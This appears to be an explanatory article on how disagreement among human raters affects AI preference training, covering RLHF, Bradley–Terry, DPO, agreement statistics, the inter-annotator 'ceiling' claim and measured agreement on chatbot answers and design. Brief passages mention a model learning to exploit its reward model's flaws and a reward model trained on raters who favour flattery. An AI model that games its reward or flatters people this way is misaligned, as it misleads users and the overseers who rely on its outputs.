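# Does disagreement among human raters limit what AI can learn from subjective judgments?

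## How AI learns from human judgments, and how disagreement is measured

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads two outputs from a model for the same request and chooses the better one. Each choice is called a pairwise comparison, and developers use thousands of them, collected in a preference dataset, to train the model further. Raters often disagree, and many researchers have treated their level of agreement as an upper limit on how well a model can perform. This belief affects which datasets researchers keep using and when they declare a problem solved.

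### Why developers ask people

Developers can automatically reward a model for success on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that passes its tests. Writing has no standard solution to check against, as *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of story generation, points out. The same is true of much of design, advice and ordinary conversation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, because a program can't easily verify its creativity, pace and plot.

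Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses an example to illustrate that a reader can't look up which of two poems is better the way they can look up who the president of the United States is. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The first poem rhymes in tidy couplets, while the second rhymes more loosely and plays on the idea that a goldfish has three seconds of memory.

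Instead of asking raters, a developer could use real-world outcomes such as paper acceptances, citations, book deals and upvotes on jokes. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million of these outcomes for 2.8 million texts. But citations and book deals can take months or years, and they exist only for work that has already been made public, while a rater can compare two new drafts in minutes. Lambert says a core reason why learning from raters' judgments works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

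People's judgment matters even in fields with automatic checks, because people still decide which code to merge and which proof deserves a prize. Spangher and colleagues split a preference into four parts: what a program can check, what people can describe in words, what people share but cannot put into words, and a remainder, which is harder to interpret because it combines noise with personal preference. To estimate the third part, they trained one model on the texts and another only on program checks and written criteria, then compared how well the two predicted people's choices. The model trained on the texts did better in every field, with a gap of 8% to 26% across the maths tasks and 8% to 28% across the coding tasks.

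### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to answer requests, since a raw model only continues the text it is given. Second, the model writes pairs of answers, such as two poems about goldfish, and raters choose between them. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer for quality. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises large departures from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the language model can learn to exploit its flaws.

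Wang and colleagues built a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons using more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses. Each rater either chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both responses. Raters also explained their judgments in a sentence or two.

Most reward models are themselves language models, altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

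P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over the raters' choices, where P is the probability the model assigned to the chosen answer. The penalty grows as P falls.

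This formula can represent disagreement. Suppose four raters out of five prefer the couplets. The average penalty is lowest when the formula gives the couplets a probability of 80%, which happens at a gap of about 1.39. A unanimous vote would widen the gap and an even split would close it, so the reward model learns from a divided vote how strongly to favour the winner. It does not learn why the fifth rater dissented, because the gap would be the same whether one rater in five was careless or one reader in five disliked couplets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model deliberately minimal and adds that it does not treat human values as literally a single number.

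Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without training a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed earlier version of the model. DPO replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with a scaled logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier version, so it depends on the raters' choices just as RLHF does.

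Developers now get many of their comparisons from AI models, which are cheaper than people. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters drawn at random choose the same output. It is lower than the size of the majority might suggest. If four of five raters prefer the couplets, the five raters form ten possible pairs, and six of those pairs agree. An 80% majority therefore gives a 60% agreement rate.

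Some agreement comes from luck. Two tossed coins match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how often each rater uses each label. The two examples below show different ways two raters can agree on eight of ten pairs of answers.

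| | Both choose the first answer | Only rater 1 chooses the first | Only rater 2 chooses the first | Both choose the second answer | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced choices | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Lopsided choices | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the balanced case, each rater chooses the first answer five times in ten, so chance alone would make them agree half the time. In the lopsided case, each chooses the first answer nine times in ten. Two people choosing independently at that rate would both pick the first answer 81% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. The raters actually agree 80% of the time, which is slightly less than chance, so kappa is below zero.

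Real data also show that kappa can be low when raters agree on most cases. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used records of two vets who had examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all the dogs. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but changed the agreed cases to roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, kappa rose to 0.77. They also caution that the popular scales for calling a kappa "slight" or "excellent" use somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. Agreement and kappa can diverge in a similar way with AI graders. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models graded legal answers and agreed 84.3% of the time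 on faithfulness, yet kappa was lower for faithfulness than for the other qualities they graded.

Pairwise comparisons usually avoid the worst of this problem. If the developer shuffles which answer appears first, raters choose each position about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for video, reports a mean agreement between raters of 59.4% over 240 comparisons. The formula gives a kappa of 0.19, close to the reported 0.18. A kappa that looks very low can therefore occur alongside a modest but real majority in the choices.

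Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters and for missing ratings. On an ordered scale, alpha and weighted versions of kappa can both treat small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. Wang and colleagues report a high weighted kappa of 0.89 for their dataset, but they calculated it after keeping only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most and discarding pairs where even those three were far apart. The raters' agreement before this cleaning was presumably lower.

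### The ceiling claim

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe the common belief that a model's predictions cannot agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. An early version appears in Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, which deals with programs that identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. They based their bound on the idea that unreliable human judgments limit how well anyone can measure such a program. Other researchers made a bolder claim, and one paper on software requirements described average agreement as an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier". The two claims differ because a program may be excellent even when human judgments are too poor to show it.

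Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched the literature and hired a professional search service to find the origin of the belief that agreement between raters limits how well a machine can perform. They quote six papers that state this limit, some by leading figures in language research. None of the six cited a source, and neither search found an authoritative one. The search service found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had scored above their raters' agreement. Most of those comparisons were between agreement and a different kind of accuracy score, which makes them imperfect counterexamples, but they were enough to show that the claimed limit needed a supporting argument, which nobody had provided.

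The belief that agreement between raters sets a ceiling on model performance persisted anyway. By March 2022 the paper had only seven citations, according to Richie and colleagues, who still found the ceiling in well-cited articles, university lectures and the slides for a standard textbook. They suggest that the belief seemed plausible because most models of the time did score below human agreement, and models tend to score better on tasks where raters agree more. It was also appealing, since a model that matched the raters' level could be considered perfect. In 2015 one research group paid for a new set of human ratings partly because it judged that models had reached the ceiling on existing tests of word similarity. Richie and colleagues' own simulations, in which models regularly exceeded the agreement between simulated raters, suggest that the old tests were still of some use.

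Some recent papers still treat agreement among raters as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. *UrbanAlign* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two city scenes people find safer, livelier or more depressing. The paper splits the raters into two random groups and reports that the groups' majorities agreed on safety 81.6% of the time. The model scored 81.8% on safety, and the paper calls the category "fully solved within the noise margin". *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, puts the "natural upper bound" at 74.1%, which is how often a single designer agreed with the majority of a panel of five.

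These two figures are both called ceilings, but they measure different things. A ceiling, properly speaking, is the best score that any predictor could reach against a stated target, and there are three targets that people tend to run together:

- One rater: the model has to guess which poem a particular reader, drawn at random, will choose.
- The majority: the model has to guess the majority label, meaning the poem that most of the raters chose.
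- Underlying quality: the model has to identify or write the poem that is better by whatever standard the ratings should track, if such a standard exists apart from the ratings.

In *TASTE*, a typical designer scores 74.1% at guessing the majority's favourite. A model that always named that favourite would score 100% on the same test, and *TASTE* acknowledges that a model could score above 74.1%. In everyday use, the claim that a model can be no better than its raters is usually about underlying quality, which neither figure measures.

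The cause of the disagreement matters as much as the target. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading a poem or clicking the wrong button. The task may be unclear, as when nobody has told the raters whether the poem is for a toddler or a literary magazine. Or the raters may differ in taste, with one reliably preferring couplets and another looser verse, and neither of them mistaken. Some researchers have favored the first two explanations. Boguslav and Cohen note that a few researchers whose systems had scored above their raters' agreement felt they had to explain the result. They relied on typical assumptions about low agreement, namely that it reflects a badly defined or difficult problem, poor guidelines or, commonly, poor raters. Wang and colleagues, who discarded pairs with large disagreement, were less sure of the cause. They write that either the task was too subjective or the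 raters had missed something important.

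## What the arithmetic of disagreement caps, and what it does not

How far disagreement limits a model depends on what the model has to predict. For a choice between two outputs, the limit depends only on the share of raters who prefer each one. Suppose a large pool of readers compares the two goldfish poems and 80% prefer the couplets. A model must predict one reader's choice from the two poems, without any information about that reader.

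### The ceiling for a single comparison

Call the share who prefer the couplets p. Two readers drawn at random both choose the couplets with probability p × p, and both choose the looser poem with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.8, the agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The panel of five readers with a 4–1 split had a lower rate, 60%, because picking one reader who likes the couplets leaves only three who like them among the remaining four. In a large pool, that effect becomes negligible.

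A model that always names the couplets matches a random reader 80% of the time, and no other strategy does better. If p is the share of readers who choose the couplets and the model names them with probability q, it scores qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When p is above one half, this score is highest at q = 1. The one-rater ceiling for a comparison is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p.

The same formula shows why readers are worse than the model at predicting each other. Using one random reader's choice to predict another's means setting q equal to p. One time in five, the first reader picks the looser poem, and that prediction is wrong 80% of the time. The model does better because it always predicts the majority's choice.

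The ceiling is higher when the target is the majority preference. A model that names the couplets always matches the majority of the whole pool unless the pool is exactly tied. But test-makers only have small panels, which can favour the less popular poem by chance. At p = 0.8, at least three out of five readers will prefer the couplets 94% of the time, so the model's expected score is 94%. At p = 0.6, the expected score is 68% for a panel of five and about 98% for a panel of 101.

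| Share of the pool preferring the more popular output | Two raters agree | Best possible match with one rater | Best possible match with a five-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All these figures assume that the model is given only the outputs. If it also had the reader's past votes, and those votes reliably favored looser verse, it could predict the dissenting vote too. With stable tastes and enough history, the one-rater ceiling could approach 100%. A reader's history would not help predict a vote that came from clicking the wrong button.

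### From an average agreement rate to a ceiling

Many datasets come with a single agreement rate, averaged over all the comparisons, which I'll call A here only as a symbol.

 The same A can go with quite different ceilings, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons.

Turning the agreement formula round gives the majority share on one comparison: if two raters agree on it with probability a, the majority share is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. This curve bends downwards, so for a fixed average, uneven agreement lowers the ceiling. The ceiling is highest when all the comparisons are equally contested. It is lowest when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, because in those two cases the agreement rate and the ceiling are equal, as the first and last rows of the table show. So:

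A ≤ one-rater ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 62% puts the best possible model's score between 62% and 74.5%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. If raters are unanimous on 24% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 76%, the model scores 24% plus half of 76%, which is 62%. If every comparison has the same split, the majority share is 74.5% on each, and so is the model's score. An agreement rate of 71% gives a range from 71% to 82.4%.

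The popular claim that a model cannot agree with a rater more often than raters agree with each other therefore holds only when raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. In any other dataset the ceiling is higher. When kappa is close to 2A − 1, as it is for shuffled pairs, the ceiling can be as high as (1 + √κ) / 2. Even a kappa of 0.24, which looks close to chance, is therefore compatible with a model that predicts a random rater's choice about three times in four.

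### Simulated raters

Richie and colleagues tested the claim on two simulated raters. Each case was a number, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A rater labelled a case positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model applies to the gap between two scores. Both raters labelled the same 100 test cases, and each labelled a different half of 1,000 training cases. The researchers then fitted the training labels with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that has the same form as the raters' rule. They ran the simulation 100 times.

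They scored agreement with F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases that are labeled positive. The model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between raters. Since the raters' probabilities are known, we can calculate the true ceiling by averaging max(p, 1 − p) over the bell curve. This gives 67.5%, or a kappa of 0.35. The model reached that ceiling even though its training labels were as noisy as the test labels.

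The two raters followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one rater who labels the same cases twice. A model can agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their earlier answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the two raters different thresholds, so that one, like a lenient reviewer, used the positive label more readily. The raters then agreed less with each other, and the model's lead over them grew because it had learned a threshold between theirs. This put it closer to each rater than they were to each other.

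The researchers also made some models badly specified by hiding from them a second number that influenced the raters' labels. Similarly, a real reward model might receive the text of a web page without the layout that raters saw. The researchers tried 27 combinations of thresholds, rater consistency and hidden influence. A model that always chose the likelier label fell below the raters' agreement in only one, where the raters were highly consistent, shared a threshold and gave the hidden number half as much weight as the visible one. When the model instead chose labels at random according to its estimated probabilities, it fell short in seven, so part of its usual advantage comes from consistently choosing the likelier label.

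The simulations show that agreement among raters is not a ceiling in general, and that a model that falls short of it may be missing information or a pattern the raters share. But Richie and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations are very simple. A model that judges stories may lack many things that readers notice, so the results do not show that any particular model will beat its raters' agreement.

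### Marks on a scale

Similar reasoning applies when raters give marks instead of choosing between two outputs. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each mark as a true score plus a random error. The true score here is the average mark the whole population of graders would give. Essay datasets often use the mean of two graders' marks as the target, which cancels part of the error.

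If the two graders' errors are independent and equally large, and their marks have a correlation of ρ, then a model that predicted every true score perfectly would have a correlation with the mean mark of

√(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.82. Uto applied the method to two public datasets, using weighted kappa. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the graders' average agreement was 0.501 and the estimated ceiling was 0.816. On ASAP, a set of student essays, the figures were 0.754 and 0.926.

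The strongest models in the comparison averaged 0.685 on ELLIPSE and 0.817 on ASAP. Both scores are above the graders' agreement and below the ceiling. The models' developers used slightly different test set-ups, so the comparison is approximate. Uto also cautions that the real ceiling may be lower if graders share biases. If both graders overmark an essay for the same reason, averaging their scores does not remove the error.

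### Why real ceilings are hard to estimate

The ceiling for a comparison depends on p, the split in a large population, but a dataset usually has only a few raters per item, and small panels make people look more united than they are. Suppose three raters choose by tossing coins. They are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority contains 75% of the panel on average. Using that share as the ceiling would be wrong, because no model could do better than 50%. With five raters tossing coins, the average majority is still 69%. Adding raters reduces the bias, but it is always upward, because the majority is whichever side chance puts ahead.

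The 74.1% ceiling in *TASTE* would be too high as an estimate of how well a model could predict another designer, because it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. The five designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, so two different designers agreed 57.6% of the time. Agreement between different people does not have this bias, and it implies a ceiling between 57.6% and 69.5% for predicting one rater.

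In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined how much the estimated ceiling depends on the method, and separated three ways to score a model: against one random rater, against the majority of the raters who happened to label the item, and against the full distribution of labels. In the third case, as in reward-model training, the best probability for the couplets is 80%, which gives an average penalty of 0.50. As long as readers disagree, the penalty stays above zero even for a model that predicts their disagreement perfectly.

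Inoshita's main test used GoEmotions, a dataset of nearly 58,000 texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.41 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely available classifier failed to match a random rater 38.8% of the time. Inoshita then estimated how much of the classifier's error was irreducible, meaning that no model could avoid it given the same texts and raters. The answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 of the total:

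- Using the observed label shares after subtracting an estimate of careless labelling gave about 0.38.
- Using the observed shares as they stood gave about 0.52.
- Methods that correct for small panels gave between 0.90 and 1.03.

The true share cannot exceed 1, because the classifier would then have made fewer errors than the minimum. Inoshita treats a calculated share above 1 as a warning that the estimate of the minimum is too high, that test labels have leaked into training or that the scoring methods do not match. Depending on which estimate they chose, researchers could conclude that most of the classifier's errors were avoidable or that none were.

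A simulation in which the true minimum error was 26.1% shows the size of the small-panel bias. Estimates from the observed shares were too low by 7.2 percentage points with three raters per item and by 4.4 points with five. One standard correction made the estimates too high, by 6.4 and 4.0 points. Another was almost exactly right, but the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes.

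Inoshita accepted a claim only if it held under the most cautious estimate and for both seven and four classes of emotion. The only claim that met this standard was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. This estimate is deliberately low, and the true share could be much larger. With so few raters, the method cannot fully separate carelessness from real ambiguity. In a simulation based on GoEmotions, it estimated the minimum error at 21.6% when the true value was 37.3%.

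Any such ceiling also applies only to a particular group of raters, set of instructions and kind of input. A model given audio of the speaker might exceed a ceiling estimated from text alone, and the estimate would still be correct for text.

### Correcting a score for noisy raters

A developer who has only an agreement rate can still make a rough correction. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *TripScore* for a system that scores travel plans. They had 203 travel experts judge 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Each expert could choose either itinerary or neither, so there were K = 3 options.

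The correction assumes that each comparison has a correct answer and that every rater finds it with the same probability, r. It also assumes that raters err independently, and that their errors are symmetric, meaning that each wrong option is equally likely. Two raters then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

Solving for r gives

r = (1 + √((K − 1)(KA − 1))) / K

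The experts agreed 71.69% of the time, so r is about 83.9%. With only two options, the formula becomes (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, which is the upper end of the range for the one-rater ceiling. Using the correction therefore amounts to assuming that all comparisons are equally contested, which gives the highest ceiling.

Even a model that always found the correct answer would match these experts only 83.9% of the time. To adjust a real model's score, let M be the rate at which it matches a rater. Its estimated accuracy is

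((K − 1)M + r − 1) / (Kr − 1)

Qu and colleagues entered a raw score of 60.29% into the formula and obtained an adjusted score of 68.9%, or about 82% of the experts' estimated accuracy. However, the formula is meant for the rate at which the system matches a single expert, and their raw score measures how often it matched the majority of the experts. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time. Replacing r with that figure reduces the adjusted score to about 62%, which removes most of the apparent improvement.

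As a check, the researchers used the formula to predict how often all three experts would agree, and the prediction of about 59% was close to the observed 59.0%. This is weaker support than it seems, because with two options the pairwise agreement rate alone determines how often three raters all agree. With three options, three-way agreement also depends on how often all three experts choose differently, which was rare. The check therefore cannot show whether errors were spread evenly over the comparisons, or whether the experts were making errors at all. If some experts like busy itineraries and others like relaxed ones, r measures how popular the leading taste is rather than how accurate the experts are.

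### Accuracy against an unobserved truth

Even if each comparison has a correct answer that nobody has observed, the level of agreement limits how accurate the raters can be. Their average accuracy is how often a random rater matches the correct answer. The correct answers are one possible set of predictions, and no set of predictions can match random raters more often than the one-rater ceiling allows. With two options and 62% agreement, the raters' average accuracy is therefore at most 74.5%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because raters who agree on everything may all be wrong.

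Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived a looser limit of √A on the raters' average accuracy, which holds for any number of options. Two raters who are both correct must agree, so the agreement rate A is at least the chance that both are correct. They assume that when one rater is correct, another is at least as likely to be correct as usual, which makes that chance at least the product of the two raters' accuracies.

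They also derived a minimum for the model's accuracy. It is the rate at which the model matches the raters' combined label, on the further assumption that where this label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. If the model's minimum exceeds the raters' maximum, we can conclude without knowing the correct answers that the model is more accurate than the average rater.

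To test these assumptions, the researchers generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. The workers were right 84% of the time about colours and 54% about shapes. Both assumptions held. With enough workers per picture, the limits correctly showed that the stronger model was better than the average worker.

The researchers then turned to language tasks with no known answers. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the raters' estimated maximum was 87.9%. The best model matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time, and the researchers' confidence that it beat the average rater was above 99.9%. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 93.9% and 97.1%, but the smaller test set reduced the confidence to 62%. When the sentiment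 task had five grades, no model exceeded the raters' estimated maximum.

These conclusions depend on the assumption about the model's errors, which is hardest to defend for a model trained on the raters' own labels. Suppose raters unanimously choose the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons because it sounds more confident, and the model learns to do the same. It will match the combined label every time but be right only 80% of the time. The experiment with coloured shapes could not reveal this problem because the models learned from generated pictures and had no chance to copy the workers' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers wherever possible to check the assumptions.

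### Predicting raters and producing good work

A writing model can write a new poem instead of predicting which of two existing poems a reader will choose. The 80–20 split over the goldfish poems limits how well anyone can predict the next reader's choice, but it doesn't limit how good a third poem can be. If 95% of the same readers preferred the third poem to the couplets, two of them picked at random would agree on that comparison 90.5% of the time, even though their tastes hadn't changed.

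Agreement therefore depends on which outputs a developer compares. Readers may split almost evenly between two excellent drafts of similar quality, but vote unanimously when choosing between a competent draft and a garbled one. As a model improves and its drafts become harder to tell apart, raters may agree less often.

High agreement doesn't guarantee quality. If every reader favors flattery, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still train a writing model to flatter. None of the formulas includes a term for the quality of an output, so we can't use them to tell whether training on divided votes limits how good a model's work can be.

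## Measured agreement on chatbot answers, writing, design and advice

The formulas for a ceiling start from an agreement rate, which researchers have measured for many kinds of AI output. When people compare a pair of chatbot answers, designs or pieces of professional work, the rate at which any two of them choose the same one is usually between 55% and 80%, compared with 50% by chance. The rate varies with the kind of work, which outputs the researchers paired, and whether they deleted disputed ratings before calculating it.

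### Early figures for chatbot answers

Some of the best-known figures are several years old and describe answers from much weaker models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers paid raters to compare summaries of posts from the discussion website Reddit. Two raters agreed 72% of the time on the training data. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time on one part of the data, so knowing the task well did not make them noticeably more consistent. OpenAI also selected its raters, keeping only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough during training, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

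InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from a much wider range of requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who ranked its training answers agreed 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened them for ability to spot harmful outputs and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. A second set, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not explain the agreement. However, OpenAI told its contractors to skip very unclear requests, which probably removed some disagreements.

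*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with rates of agreement between two crowdworkers. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's summary data is about 73%. Hiring may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic chose crowdworkers who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the AI, and did not filter them by agreement.

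OpenAI also took the majority choice of three raters, which increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting should produce this increase whether the outvoted raters had made mistakes or simply had less common tastes, so the increase is not evidence for either explanation.

Later studies found similar rates. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had four native English speakers with university degrees judge each pair of answers. On average, each rater agreed with the other three 67.0% of the time, and this average ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

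Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for a single overall preference between two answers. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer. To give an overall preference, each rater has to weigh helpfulness against safety, so two raters who agree that one answer is safer and the other more helpful can still prefer different answers.

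### How many comparisons are contested

Researchers need individual ratings to see how disagreement is distributed across comparisons, but many public datasets contain only the combined result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual ratings for two datasets of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a response slightly better, significantly better or tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

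A pair counted as diverging when raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also had lower agreement by weighted kappa, at 0.268 compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers also counted pairs where each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. This stricter definition reverses the order of the datasets, with 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 meeting it. The difference may partly come from the method, since a two-point gap between scores counted as a strong preference in HelpSteer2, while MultiPref's raters stated the strength of their preference directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to taste and unclear requests, but that claim needs separate evidence.

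### How filtering creates agreement

The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Wang and colleagues also filtered its successor, HelpSteer3, before calculating the weighted kappa of 0.89. They number the six grades from −3, for a much better first response, to +3, for a much better second one, with no zero. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the pair if any rater rejected both responses.
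2. Keep the three ratings that are closest together and delete the others.
3. Remove the pair if those three ratings still differ by more than two points.
4. Average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five readers compare the two goldfish poems and give grades of −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. Three prefer the first poem and two prefer the second, so only four of the ten pairs of readers agree on which is better. Step 2 keeps −2, −2 and −1 and deletes the two ratings that favour the second poem, including the +3, which means much better. The remaining ratings differ by only one point, so the comparison passes step 3. Their average rounds to −2, and the dataset records that three readers unanimously preferred the first poem.

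With five raters, step 3 never removes a comparison, because at least three of the five must prefer the same response, and three grades on the same side can differ by at most two points. With three or four raters, the step removes some disputes. After it, two remaining raters can favour opposite responses only if both gave the mildest grade, because −1 and +1 are two points apart and any other opposing grades are further apart.

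By our calculation, this procedure would create agreement even among raters who ignored the responses and chose each grade by rolling a die. With five such raters, the filter would remove no comparisons, and their weighted kappa after filtering would be about 0.89, or about 0.83 if −1 and +1 count as one step apart instead of two. With three, the filter would remove 72% of the comparisons, and the rest would have a kappa of about 0.83, or about 0.76 with the one-step count.

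Many of Wang and colleagues' raters had relevant degrees or work experience, and the researchers credit the high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But filtering alone could produce a similar figure, so we can infer very little from the 0.89 about how often the raters originally agreed. HelpSteer2 gives a rough idea of how much filtering might raise kappa. Its scores had a kappa of 0.389 before filtering, while a later set of direct comparisons from the same project had 0.878 after filtering. The two figures come from different rating methods, so we can't attribute the whole gap to filtering.

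Deleting unusual ratings may still be a sensible way to prepare training data. But the kappa calculated after deleting them is not good evidence that people agree about chatbot answers, or a good estimate of how accurately new raters' judgments can be predicted at best.

### Design

Professional designers disagree about as often as people who rate chatbot answers. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile app screens. Two designers agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.248. The highest possible accuracy for predicting one designer's choice is therefore between 62.4% and 74.9%.

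Agreement depended on what the screen was for. Designers agreed 72% of the time on forms and 66% to 68% on lists, diallers and search pages. They agreed only 54% to 57% of the time on login pages, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that a form has a clear main action, which gives designers a shared basis for judgment. Designers also expressed stronger preferences on the kinds of screen where they agreed more.

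The designers agreed much less about the strength of a preference. They could rate either screen "better" or "much better", and when Peng and colleagues counted only exact matches on this four-way scale, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.104. One designer chose "better" for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%. Two designers could therefore prefer the same screen in every pair and still give different ratings for most pairs.

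*TASTE* compares disagreement among designers with disagreement among people who ranked kinds of sushi, people who rated films, and crowdworkers who ranked photo-style AI images. Two groups of five designers ranked images from four AI models on nine criteria, with a different set of 80 requests for each criterion. The other three datasets are larger, so the comparison uses random samples of five people and four items from each to match the designers' rankings.

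They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of zero means two people agree on 50% of pairs, and a tau of 0.2 means they agree on 60%. The designers' average tau ranged from 0.103 (about 55% agreement) for colour harmony to 0.224 (about 61%) for whether an image displayed the requested text correctly. Tau was 0.144 (57%) for the sushi rankings and 0.216 (61%) for the film ratings. Crowdworkers agreed more about photo-style images, with a tau of 0.302 (65%).

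The designers' agreement on overall preference fell between the levels for food and films, at 0.159 in one group and 0.163 in the other. But the disagreement may have different causes, even where the level of agreement is similar. Two designers may disagree because one of them overlooked a misspelt word, whereas someone who prefers tuna to eel has not made a mistake.

Designers did not agree more when the question was more factual. They also marked whether each image contained elements that departed from the request, choosing "no", "minor" or "major". The alphas were 0.141 and 0.165 in the two groups, slightly below the alpha of about 0.19 for their rankings. Most of the disagreement was about whether a departure was minor or did not count at all.

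### Fiction

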